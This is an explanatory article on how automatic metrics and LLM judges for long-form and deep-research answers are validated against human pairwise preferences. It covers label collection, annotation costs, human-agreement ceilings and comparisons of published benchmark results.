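# Validating automatic metrics for long-form answers against human pairwise preferences

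## Long-form answers, automatic metrics and the pairwise test

Automatic metrics for long-form answers score an AI-written answer, or pick the better of two, without a person reading them. A long-form answer runs from a paragraph to many pages and responds to a question for which no single correct text exists. Chatbots often write such answers, as do deep research systems, which search the web or a library of papers over many steps and then write a report with citations. Lengths vary widely. The literature-review answers written by human experts for *OpenScholar* (2024) averaged about 290 words, while the reports, surveys, stories and other texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 9,250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

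People can judge long-form answers, but slowly. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, paid specialists in seven fields to compare two answers at a time and explain their choice. They needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, even though the answers were short by today's standards. A developer who wants to compare many systems, or many versions of one, therefore uses an automatic metric but then has to validate it, usually by counting how often it picks the answer that a person preferred.

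Long answers have no answer key, which would allow a simpler check. Xu and colleagues, for example, used the question of why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. A language model's answer named a hormone and sun exposure, while a human answer suggested that the growing skull stretches the scalp. The expert preferred the model's answer because it covered more than one cause, but added that both had left out genetics. Neither answer could serve as the key for marking the other, because a good third answer might share few words, or even few facts, with either.

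### Kinds of metric

The oldest approach measures word overlap with a reference answer, despite this difficulty. ROUGE, the standard example, counts the words and word sequences that two texts share. When Xu and colleagues tested it on five sets of answer pairs with known human preferences, it picked the preferred answer between 43% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an answer or to choose between two. In the simplest version in *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a research question, two answers and the prompt "Which response is better?" It judges each pair twice, once in each order, because LLM judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position.

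Other metrics divide quality into criteria, such as completeness or readability, and list them in a rubric. Yifei and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of about eight items for each question, many of them taken from published survey articles. One item asks whether the answer discusses the correlation between how often terms occur in training data and how well a model reasons with numbers. A language model then rates how fully an answer deals with each item, from 0 to 4. These ratings are combined into coverage, the share of the rubric's content that the answer addresses. An obvious weakness of coverage is that longer answers can score higher. When the researchers lifted a 250-word limit, one system's answers grew from 267 to 1,431 words on average and its coverage rose from 76% to 85%. Some of that gain is real information, but coverage doesn't account for the extra time needed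 to read the longer answers.

Rubrics can also cover more than content. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RACE, a method for evaluating research reports in which a language model writes weighted criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability.

Other metrics are based on a report's citations. In *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a language model extracts the factual claims from a report and fetches the pages cited for them. Citation recall is the share of claims with at least one citation. Citation precision is the average support that the cited pages give to those claims, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Some other benchmarks count a claim towards recall only if its source supports it. Under either definition, a report could score perfectly and still fail to answer the question.

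A hybrid metric combines criterion scores with a judge's overall verdict. In the metric of Yifei and colleagues, the judge compares two answers in both orders, and each answer's total is the sum of its coverage ratings plus 4 points for each comparison it wins. Suppose answer A has 20 coverage points out of 32 and answer B has 25. If the judge prefers A both times, A wins by 28 to 25. If the judge's preference reverses with the order, each answer gains 4 points and B wins by 29 to 24.

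These metrics also differ in how many answers they evaluate at once. Pointwise metrics, such as coverage, score each answer alone, and the answer with the higher score is taken as the preferred one. In pairwise scoring, a judge compares both answers and chooses one. RACE falls between the two. It scores each report alongside a fixed reference report, because Du and colleagues found that a judge reading reports in isolation gave nearly all of them high marks.

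### The test

Whatever the metric, the test has the same form. Each example consists of a question, two answers and a human label, which records the answer that a person (or a panel) preferred. The metric makes its own choice without access to the label. Its accuracy is the share of matches:

accuracy = (pairs on which the metric's choice equals the human label) ÷ (all pairs)

For N pairs with human labels zᵢ and metric choices ẑᵢ, accuracy is (1/N) Σ 1[ẑᵢ = zᵢ], where 1[ẑᵢ = zᵢ] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues compute accuracy within each question, then average over questions, which can give a different number when some questions supply more pairs than others. If people can also declare a tie, the metric needs a rule for ties too, and random guessing no longer gives 50% accuracy.

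In an invented example, two systems, P and Q, answer ten questions. The metric is coverage of an eight-item rubric, and two readers independently say which answer they prefer.

| Question | Items covered by P | Items covered by Q | Metric's choice | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | P | P | P |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | Q | Q | Q |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | P | P | Q |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Q | P | P |
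| 5 | 8 | 6 | P | P | P |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | P | Q | Q |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | P | P | P |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | Q | Q | P |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | P | Q | Q |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | P | P | P |

Against Reader 1, the metric is wrong on questions 4, 6 and 9, so its accuracy is 70%. Against Reader 2, the same metric is also wrong on questions 3 and 8, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The two readers give the same label on eight of the ten pairs, so their inter-annotator agreement is 80%.

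All of these figures are at the instance level, meaning they concern single pairs of answers. A system-level evaluation tests whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. It does here, since P covers 5.7 items on average and Q covers 5.1, and both readers prefer P on six questions out of ten. A metric can rank systems correctly while misjudging many individual answers, because the errors partly cancel in the averages.

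Real results show the same gap. Du and colleagues collected expert scores for four systems' reports on 50 tasks. A plain judge prompt agreed with the experts on only 58.89% of pairs, yet its average scores for the systems had a linear correlation of 0.989 with the experts' averages, where 1 is perfect. RACE raised pair agreement to 71.33% and the correlation only to 0.995. Because the correlation is calculated from just four points, a high value is weak evidence for a metric. Some benchmarks still report mainly system-level agreement. *LifeSearch* (2026), for instance, compares its rubric-based ranking of seven systems with a human ranking and finds a rank correlation of 0.89.

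### Why people compare instead of grading

Some studies ask readers to grade each answer rather than choose between two. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated each of 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Grades seem more informative than choices, but they require a shared standard. Two careful readers may mean different things by a 7, and without a correct text there is little to calibrate their grades against.

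Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, give the usual case for pairwise preferences. Annotators do not have to learn and apply exact definitions of every criterion, comparing is closer to how people make decisions, and a direct comparison can reveal a small difference that two separate grades would hide. However, a preference alone does not show how much better an answer was, or why. Xu and colleagues go further and doubt that a single overall judgement of a long answer means much, given how differently their experts weighed completeness, factual accuracy and ease of reading.

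A paper may report "pairwise agreement" even if nobody was asked to choose between two answers, because grades and rankings can both be converted into pairwise preferences. With grades, the answer with the higher grade wins the pair. *DEER* (2025) does this with expert ratings of 45 reports and counts equal ratings as ties. Hwang and colleagues had experts award gold, silver and bronze to three reports at a time, then derived three pairwise preferences from each ranking.

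### What depends on the result

Once a metric has passed the test, researchers use it where no human labels exist. Yifei and colleagues ranked 18 systems by running about 7,700 comparisons with the judge that agreed best with their experts. People would have needed more than 1,900 hours for these comparisons at 15 minutes each, the lower end of what Xu's experts took. Other developers then use the resulting scales to evaluate their own systems. For example, *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) reports its system's standing by the RACE score on DeepResearch Bench. A few also add a human check. *QUEST* (2026) supplements its automatic scores with a blind ranking, in which four annotators ordered the reports of four systems on 100 tasks.

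Training also depends on the pairwise test, because researchers use the same kind of data to test reward models, which score a system's outputs during training so that it learns to produce whatever scores well. Chen and colleagues describe several collections, including RewardBench, that pair a chosen answer with a rejected one for each prompt. A fault in a reward model probably matters more than one in a leaderboard metric, because training pushes the system towards it; if the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the system's answers will get longer.

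### Reported agreement

Validating metrics against pairwise preferences is common but not universal. Hwang and colleagues, who were validating ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions, surveyed 12 benchmarks for research-style answers that check their metrics against human judgements. Six of the 12, including ScholarQA-CS2, use pairwise preferences. Newer papers also use them. *CompareDR* (2026) shows reviewers two anonymised reports and asks for A, B or a tie. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which covers reports with images, has three experts judge each pair and takes the majority.

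The survey lists agreement between metrics and people from 50% to 75%, but its entries don't all measure the same thing. The table lists the six benchmarks, using figures from the original papers where these are more exact, and adds MMDeepResearch-Bench. One of the six, DeepResearch-ReportEval, comes from *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025).

| Benchmark | Agreement between people | Agreement of metric with people | What the metric's figure counts |
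|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (Hwang and colleagues) | 55.0% | 51.6% | Pairs, with ties as a third outcome |
| *OpenScholar* | 68% | about 50% | Exact matches on a five-point scale |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval (*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*) | none listed | 61.11% | Exact matches between rankings of three reports |
| DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues) | 68.44% | 71.33% | Pairs, derived from expert scores |
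| *MMDeepResearch-Bench* | 69.8% | 73.5% | Pairs, against the majority preference |
| ResearchQA (Yifei and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | Pairs, with part credit when the metric ties |
| *DeepResearchGym* | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 | Pairs without ties, corrected for chance |

Two of the percentages are not comparable with the rest. The figure for *OpenScholar* is how often a judge matched the human's exact score out of five, which random guessing would do 20% of the time. The 61.11% for DeepResearch-ReportEval comes from rankings on 120 questions, and each question probably contributed three units to the count, such as the three places in the ranking. That would make the figure 220 out of 360, whereas 61.11% of 120 questions would be 73.3, which is not a whole number.

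*DeepResearchGym* uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The lowest of the benchmark's five results is 0.72, for its coverage metric, and the other four lie between 0.84 and 0.89. If each side wins half the time, a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to agreement on 86% of pairs, and 0.87 to about 94%. Among the figures that count pairs, agreement therefore ranges from 51.6% to well above the 75% at the top of the survey's list. Agreement between the human judges varies about as much, and in two of the rows the metric matches the human label more often than the judges match one another.

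## Collecting the human preferences

Some of the spread in these figures comes from the human labels and would remain even if every benchmark used the same metric. Whoever collects the labels must choose the questions, the answers to compare, the judges, and which verdicts the judges may give. Each choice can raise or lower a metric's accuracy.

### An expert study from 2023

Early comparisons of long answers relied on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks who usually have no training in the subject. Xu and colleagues doubted that such workers could tell whether an answer about blood clots was correct, so they hired 13 specialists in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. Of 35 candidates who completed a paid trial, only these 13 both qualified and wanted to continue.

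The questions came from two Reddit forums, r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians. The researchers used only questions from July to December 2021, because the model under test, a version of GPT-3, was trained on data up to June 2021 and might have memorised older threads. Each field had 20 questions, for a total of 140 pairs. A highly upvoted human answer was paired with a GPT-3 answer in 75 pairs and with a less popular human answer in the other 65. The experts had to choose the answer they preferred, say whether the decision was difficult, and write a paragraph explaining their choice.

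The 260 judgments cover the fields unevenly. Biology and history had three experts each, physics and economics had two each, and the other three fields had one each, so 60 of the 140 pairs have a single label. This affects the study's best-known result, that experts preferred the model's answer 61.8% of the time, because that figure gives each field equal weight. If every judgment counts equally, the model won 78 of 145, or 54%. This is lower because history supplied almost a third of these judgments and its experts chose the model only 24% of the time, compared with 90% in economics and law.

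To find out what drove the choices, Xu and colleagues took 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 by crowdworkers who had compared answers for WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. They recorded which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which one decided the choice. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers chose an answer for being concise or specific more often than the experts did. Ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality in both groups.

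This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two groups judged different questions. The experts also wrote much more (174 words on average against 46), which gave them more room to mention any given factor. Their form asked about factual errors, neglected parts of the question, irrelevant material and ease of reading, but not about conciseness or specific detail. Two identical groups would produce a split as uneven as the 12 to 6 on completeness about one time in five. The difference in factual accuracy is too large to be chance, though the form may account for part of it.

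### Choosing questions and answers

The choice of questions can make the judges' task easy or hard. Yifei and colleagues, who took their questions from survey articles, had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how much good answers to each question could vary, and dropped every question that scored above 4. This probably helps experts agree, but it also removes open-ended questions, which two good answers may approach quite differently. A metric's accuracy on the remaining questions may therefore not hold for open-ended ones.

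Lv, Zhou and colleagues (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026) wanted enough preferences to train a model that writes rubrics, so they generated more than 5,000 questions instead of collecting them from users. They built a graph of people, places and concepts from web pages, had a language model write questions that connect several of them, and reworded the results with GPT-5.

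Mixing tasks from different benchmarks can also mislead. *CompareDR* has 20 Chinese and 20 English tasks, but one of its three source benchmarks supplied 12 of the English tasks and none of the Chinese ones. If a metric did better in one language, the reason could be the different mix of benchmarks.

The choice of systems probably matters even more. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their metric's agreement with experts for subsets of the six systems in their study. Agreement was 43.4% for the two best systems, which were close in quality, and 83.7% for the best and the worst, where the experts also agreed with one another more often. Each figure comes from roughly 40 pairs of answers if all six systems appeared equally often, but a 40-point difference is still too large to be due to chance. Adding a weak system to the comparison can therefore raise a metric's published accuracy.

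Some researchers keep only hard pairs. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors or disorganised citations, then kept the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from a strong report paired with a poor one. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) leaves out pairs whose automatic scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100. *CompareDR* instead samples its 80 pairs from small, medium and large gaps in automatic score. The right choice depends on how the metric will be used. A developer comparing two versions of one system needs close pairs, while accuracy on mixed pairs is more informative for someone comparing very different products.

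### Choosing the judges

Most recent studies look for annotators with advanced degrees, but a degree doesn't guarantee that an annotator knows the subject of a question. Yifei and colleagues recruited 31 PhD-level annotators across eight fields. Fifteen listed natural language processing, but only one listed genetics, one economics and one psychology. Lv and colleagues used 16 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, who judged questions on many subjects and could skip pairs outside their expertise.

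Lv and colleagues also trained their annotators. Each one first judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 80%. Later batches contained hidden practice pairs, and anyone who fell below 80% had to stop and retrain. The researchers say they wanted annotators to share an understanding of the criteria, without enforcing one taste. But the threshold must also select for taste to some extent, since a careful reader who values other things would fail too. High agreement among annotators who have passed such a test is therefore weak evidence of how far untrained readers would agree.

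Studies differ in how many people judge each pair. One member of the project team judged every pair in *CompareDR*, so nobody can calculate how often a second person would have chosen differently. A second judge reveals disagreements and a third can settle them by majority vote, but using three judges for every pair triples the work. It is quicker to have a second person judge only a sample. For *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, second experts re-judged 400 examples, 100 from each of four disciplines. The 17 students and industry researchers in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) all received the same four questions so that their agreement could be measured, but four is too few for a precise estimate.

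### What the judges see and answer

If two answers seem equally good, a judge can declare a tie or guess. Hwang and colleagues allowed ties, and Yifei and colleagues offered both "tie" and "both bad". Lv and colleagues prohibited ties because, in pilot studies, the option made borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. They relied on the majority of at least three votes to handle the remaining uncertainty. This doesn't work if there is no real preference to find, because three random votes for one answer or the other also always produce a majority. Lv and colleagues told annotators that if the criteria conflicted, they should put answering the actual question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Some labels on close pairs may therefore reflect the researchers' priorities.

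Ties are too common to ignore. They made up about 26% of 17,598 comparisons of model-written answers collected for WebGPT, and Xu and colleagues removed them before testing metrics. A useful compromise is the form Xu and colleagues used for their own annotations, where annotators had to choose one answer and separately report whether the choice was difficult.

Formatting raises a similar problem. Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to one format so that no system could win on appearance. They suspect that the conversion harmed the reports of Elicit, a commercial research assistant, which the experts ranked fifth of six and the metric ranked second. Without Elicit, agreement between the metric and the experts rises from 51.6% to 58.9%. But the text itself may have been unclear, since other experts often found the claims in Elicit's reports confusing in a separate check of citations.

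Lv and colleagues kept headings, bold text and citations. They told annotators to disregard headings, bold text and bullet points unless they made the report more coherent or a better fit for the question, and to check whether the citations supported the claims instead of counting them. Keeping the original formatting suits a metric meant to predict what readers of the finished product will prefer. Uniform formatting is better for judging content, if someone checks the converted reports for damage. In either case, annotators should see the answers in random order and without the systems' names.

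Finally, judges can explain their choices or score individual criteria. Lv and colleagues required annotators to give their main reason in one to three sentences, used only for quality checks, and invited them to rate their confidence. Low-confidence pairs were reviewed again. Yifei and colleagues had experts rate from 0 to 4 how fully each answer covered every rubric item, so the researchers could check the coverage ratings directly as well as the final choice between answers.

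### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

Hwang and colleagues tested how two of these decisions affect the result: whether judges score single criteria, and how well they know the subject. The ScholarQA-CS2 metric averages an LLM judge's scores for coverage, relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision and citation recall. The researchers hired five experts through the freelancing site Upwork, four in computer science and one in mathematics, and collected labels in three settings.

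The largest setting used 200 questions from real users, assigned at random. For each question, an expert read reports by three of the six systems and ranked them by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings gave 600 pairs, and two experts labelled every pair. Ranking three reports saves reading time, because an expert who judged the same three pairs separately would have to read each report twice. The pairs are not independent, though, because an expert who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

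In the near-expert setting, the four computer scientists sorted unused questions into those within, near and outside their expertise. They dropped the questions outside their expertise, and each took five of the rest, prioritizing those within it. Before ranking the reports, they also judged them on the metric's four criteria. They ticked irrelevant passages, rated on a five-point scale how fully each report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. The whole task took 90 minutes per question, about twice as long as ranking alone, and produced 60 pairs from 20 questions.

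The deep-expert setting used the same procedure, but all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, which gave 25 questions and 75 pairs. The metric agreed with the experts' overall preferences less often than in the near-expert setting (57.3% against 65.0%), but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. Hwang and colleagues read it as a sign that LLM judges resemble general researchers more than true specialists. But the deep-expert setting also had new questions, added the mathematician, and replaced Elicit with another system, Falcon, because the researchers could no longer get access to Elicit.

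A follow-up tested how firmly the experts held their views. The researchers took the ten questions in each setting where the experts' and the metric's overall scores differed most. They then highlighted 151 places where the two disagreed about relevance. The experts saw the LLM judge's reasoning where there was any, and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. In both settings, they kept their answer only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

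This difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats all 151 disagreements as independent, even though they come from 20 reports and at most five people. The procedure also favoured switching, since the experts read an argument for the judge's answer and none for their own. Because the researchers picked the worst disagreements, the 15% to 17% figure doesn't apply to ordinary labels. Even so, experts often change their first answer when they look again at a contested label.

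### Labels from votes

Experts can label hundreds or perhaps thousands of pairs. For larger numbers, researchers use existing votes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million pairs covering about 300,000 questions. Expert labels for all of them would cost over $4 million at the 2023 rate of $3.25 per judgment.

The pairs come from three existing collections. Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' replies, has about 33,000 conversations, and the data that Xu and colleagues compiled has about 17,000 questions. Well over 90% of the pairs come from SHP-2, a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 labels a comment as preferred over an earlier one if it has a higher score, on the reasoning that it had less time to collect votes.

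This rule deals with the advantage of being early, but it makes the preferred answer always the later one, so anything typical of late comments, such as building on what others have written, also distinguishes preferred answers from the others. Voters may not have compared the two answers or even read both. People wrote these comments, so a metric that does well on them may do worse on AI-written answers.

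The 65 human-written pairs from 2023 give a rough idea of how well votes match expert opinion. Xu and colleagues report that experts preferred the highly upvoted answer 62.4% of the time, again averaged over fields. Counting every judgment equally gives 74 of 115, or 64%. Both rates are better than chance, but experts still often disagreed with the votes. The researchers didn't select their pairs by SHP-2's timing rule, so agreement may differ for SHP-2.

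Each kind of label therefore measures something different. An expert's label records what a qualified reader concludes after studying both answers. A crowdworker's label records what an ordinary reader finds clear and useful, with facts checked only against the sources the study supplies. Forum scores record what a community rewarded, which may include humour or good timing. Votes on *SciArena* fall between these kinds, as researchers cast them voluntarily. *SciArena* checked a sample of its votes by sorting them into clearly reasonable, vague and wrong, and anyone using votes could do the same.

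Collections that mix labels from different sources need particular care, because a single accuracy score averages over labels that mean different things. For example, Jahan and colleagues tested metrics on a sample of 5,074 pairs in which about 70% of the labels come from forum scores and the rest from Chatbot Arena, experts and crowdworkers. They warn that the annotations may contain noise and advise against treating them as "absolute truth".

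### What a pair costs

The table compares the cost of a labelled pair, calculated from published times and pay. For three-way rankings, it divides the time by three.

| Study | Minutes per pair for each judge | Judges per pair | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 15–30 | 1 to 3 | $6.04 on average |
| Hwang and colleagues, ranking only | 15–17 | 2 | $15.50–$17.20 |
| Hwang and colleagues, ranking and criteria | 30 | 1 | $15.50 |
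| Lv and colleagues | 10–15 | at least 3 | not published |

The low cost in the first row mostly reflects low pay. The experts in the 2023 study received $3.25 per judgment, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, compared with an average of $31 an hour in the study by Hwang and colleagues. At $31 an hour, each 2023 judgment would have cost $7.75 to $15.50. Collecting two labels for each of the 600 pairs in the ScholarQA-CS2 study cost roughly $10,000.

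Reading time hasn't increased in proportion to answer length. The answers from 2023 averaged only about 100 words, so the experts must have spent most of their 15 to 30 minutes checking facts and writing explanations. Lv and colleagues told annotators to read two research reports in full and then reread them side by side, but suggested only 10 to 15 minutes for the whole task. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, 15 minutes is enough to read two reports of about 1,900 words each, once. With longer reports, some judges probably skim despite the instructions. Cutting the time per pair is therefore a poor way to save money, and researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more pairs and more judges per pair.

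### What to record

The developers of *CompareDR* disclose that their reviewer belonged to the project team, but they didn't record how long the work took. Readers can't tell whether each pair of reports received an hour or five minutes. To interpret a set of labels, other researchers need at least the following:

- The source of the questions, the rules for dropping any, and the names, versions and dates of the systems that answered them.
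- The method of pairing the answers, especially if it used an automatic score. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, the preferred report is the one with the higher score from an LLM judge, so a test of another LLM judge on these labels is partly circular.
- Each judge's knowledge of the subject, training for the task, pay and connection with the project.
- Every individual vote, with an anonymous code for the judge. Majority labels alone hide the difference between a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote.
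- The votes from before any discussion. The three PhD-level annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* discussed their differences, which raised their agreement from 63% to about 85%, and only the lower figure describes independent judgments.
- The number of ties, and the number of pairs that the researchers discarded, with reasons. Discarding unresolved pairs removes the hardest ones.
- The text exactly as the judges saw it, the order of the answers, and the time spent on each pair.

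## How far human disagreement limits agreement

If two experts prefer different answers, a metric can agree with only one of them. 100% accuracy is therefore not a sensible target when the labels contain real disagreement, and 70% could be a poor result or nearly the best possible, depending on how much the experts disagree.

In the invented example with ten questions, the two readers chose differently on questions 3 and 8. A metric can match only one reader on each of those questions, so it can match at most 18 of the 20 labels, or 90%. In general, if two people label every pair and agree on a share A of the pairs, a metric can match at most (1 + A)/2 of the labels. This limit holds even when judges can declare ties, but it is generous because two judges who are both guessing choose the same answer half the time, and a metric can't predict which answer that will be.

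### The agreement ceiling

A stricter limit takes such chance agreement into account. Suppose we draw judges at random from a large pool of suitable people, and each judge must choose one of the two answers. For pair i, let sᵢ be the share of the pool that prefers the more popular answer. The margin mᵢ = 2sᵢ − 1 is 0 if opinion splits evenly and 1 if everyone agrees.

- Two judges choose the same answer with probability sᵢ² + (1 − sᵢ)², which equals (1 + mᵢ²)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives A = (1 + mean of m²)/2, so the mean of m² is 2A − 1.
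- The best possible metric always picks the more popular answer. It matches one judge's label with probability sᵢ = (1 + mᵢ)/2, so its accuracy, the agreement ceiling, is (1 + mean of m)/2.
- No margin exceeds 1, so m² is never larger than m. The mean of m is therefore at least 2A − 1, and the ceiling is at least A.
- The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The mean of m is therefore at most √(2A − 1), and the ceiling is at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

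If two people agree on 73% of pairs, the highest agreement a metric can reach with one person's choices is between 73% and 84%. ResearchQA reports 84% human agreement, which puts the limit between 84% and 91%, although the judges in that study could also decline to choose.

Where the limit falls within the range depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Agreement of 73% could mean that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest. No metric can then do better than 73%, because half the labels on the split pairs will go against it. But agreement would also be 73% if every pair divided people 84 to 16, and a metric that always sided with the larger group would then reach 84%. The agreement rate between two people is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them takes several labels on at least some of the pairs.

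Inter-annotator agreement is the lowest value the ceiling can take, though researchers often treat it as the ceiling itself. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) does this in its title. In that study, 80 people rated the fluency of second-language speech. The "ceiling" was the correlation between a typical rater's scores and the average of all the raters, which was only 0.62. The highest correlation a scoring system could reach with that average was about 0.99.

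The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how often experts must agree with each other for a metric's score to be within the ceiling. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM judge on 144 pairs of answers to technical questions about 5G mobile networks, and the judge matched the experts on 92.4% of them. For that score to be within the ceiling, two such experts would have to agree on at least 86% of pairs, ignoring sampling error. That level of agreement is plausible here because the questions had expert-written reference answers, which the judge could consult.

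Human disagreement doesn't explain every low score, however. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), three experts compared two research plans for each of 100 machine-learning problems. GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority on 75.3% of the pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet on 50.0%. Both were compared with the same experts' labels, so noise in the labels can't explain why Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than chance.

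### Majority labels

A majority of three labels is usually more predictable than a single label. If a share s of the pool prefers the more popular answer, the majority of three judges prefers it with probability 3s² − 2s³, which is 93% for s = 0.84. The gain disappears for pairs that split the pool evenly, because the majority is then equally likely to prefer either answer. The lower limit therefore stays at A.

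| Two people agree on | Ceiling against one label | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 56% of pairs | 56–67% | 56–75% |
| 73% of pairs | 73–84% | 73–93% |
| 84% of pairs | 84–91% | 84–98% |

These ranges assume that judges label independently, meaning that once the pool's overall preference on a pair is known, one judge's choice doesn't help predict another's. Discussion before voting breaks this assumption, and shared training can too. If annotators trained together, a ceiling calculated from their agreement may be too high for the readers the metric is supposed to represent. If the group of judges is small and fixed, a metric tuned on their earlier labels can also fit their particular tastes and exceed the ceiling for the wider pool.

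### How a metric can beat human agreement

A metric that always picks the more popular answer will agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other, because either of two people may side with the minority, while the metric never does. The two metrics that beat human agreement in the table of published results could therefore both still be below the highest achievable accuracy. Ignoring ties, human agreement of 68.44% on DeepResearch Bench allows accuracy of up to 80%, well above the metric's 71.33%. On MMDeepResearch-Bench, where the labels are majority votes, agreement of 69.8% allows up to 91%, and the metric reached 73.5%.

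The gap can look much larger, as in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), which tested an LLM judge on 50 pairs of AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each of 288 people recruited online chose the more persuasive argument in 10 pairs, so every pair received about 58 votes. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, while the judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs.

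The 72% is the judge's agreement with the majority opinion of 58 people, whereas the 56% is the agreement between one person and another. On average, 65.2% of voters were in the majority, so a typical participant matched it about 65% of the time. The judge's lead over that participant is about three pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance.

Comparing the judge with single labels leads to the same conclusion. If the majorities were equally large whether or not the judge agreed with them, the judge would match a randomly chosen participant on 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348, or about 57%, of pairs. It did somewhat better on pairs with larger majorities, which raises the estimate to about 59%. The highest possible agreement with a single label is the average majority share, roughly 65%. The judge was thus about as good as a person at predicting another person's choice. Against the majority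 of 58 voters, a metric could in principle get nearly every pair right, so 72% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Bamberger and colleagues also report a more favorable figure. They removed one participant at a time and checked whether the judge's choice had at least as much support among the remaining voters as that participant's choice. It did in 84.1% of comparisons. But the judge passes automatically whenever it makes the same choice as the participant, so even choosing by coin toss would score about 67%. A coin toss would fail only when the participant chose the majority's answer and the coin landed on the other one, which happens about 33% of the time.

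Chance-corrected statistics can be similarly misleading. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which five people labelled each item for whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement among the people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), was 0.70, and agreement between the human majority and Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.72. But the model was wrong on 11% of the items where all five people agreed. Its advantage came from the items where people disagreed. In the most disputed group, agreement among people was 0.04, while the model's agreement with the majority was 0.37. The researchers found the same pattern in preferences between chatbot answers.

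The recommendation to report results separately for different levels of human agreement is sensible, but comparing the metric with humans on items where all five annotators agreed is a little unfair to the metric. Human agreement on those items is perfect because they were selected for it, and a sixth annotator would probably have disagreed on some of them. A fairer test would leave one annotator out, select the items on which the other four agree, and compare the metric's accuracy on those items with that of the annotator left out.

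### Close and distant systems

Human agreement also depends on which systems wrote the answers. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues agreed more often when comparing a highly upvoted human answer with a less popular one than when comparing a human answer with a model's. Hwang and colleagues report more detailed results for the ScholarQA-CS2 metric, using different selections of the six systems. The last column of the table adds the (1 + A)/2 limit, because their experts could declare ties.

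| Systems compared | Experts agree | Metric agrees with experts | Most that any metric could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% | 77.6% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% | 78.5% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% | 77.5% |
| Best, middle and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% | 86.5% |

For the best and worst systems, the metric did nearly as well as any metric could. The published percentages fit 52 pairs with two labels each. The experts agreed on 38 pairs, so a metric could match at most 90 of the 104 labels, and this metric matched 87. The comparison favours the metric, though, because the researchers chose the two systems by their places in the human ranking, and the metric happened to rank the same systems first and last.

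Human disagreement alone doesn't explain why the metric agreed less with the experts on the two best systems. Hwang and colleagues say preferences are harder to judge when systems are close in quality, which lowers agreement both among the experts and between the experts and the metric. But the experts agreed on 55.3% of these pairs, almost exactly their rate for all six systems. The highest agreement the metric could have reached also barely changed, while its actual agreement fell from 51.6% to 43.4%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 38 pairs, on which the metric matched 33 of a possible 59 labels. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few pairs, but the metric may be poor at telling good reports apart.

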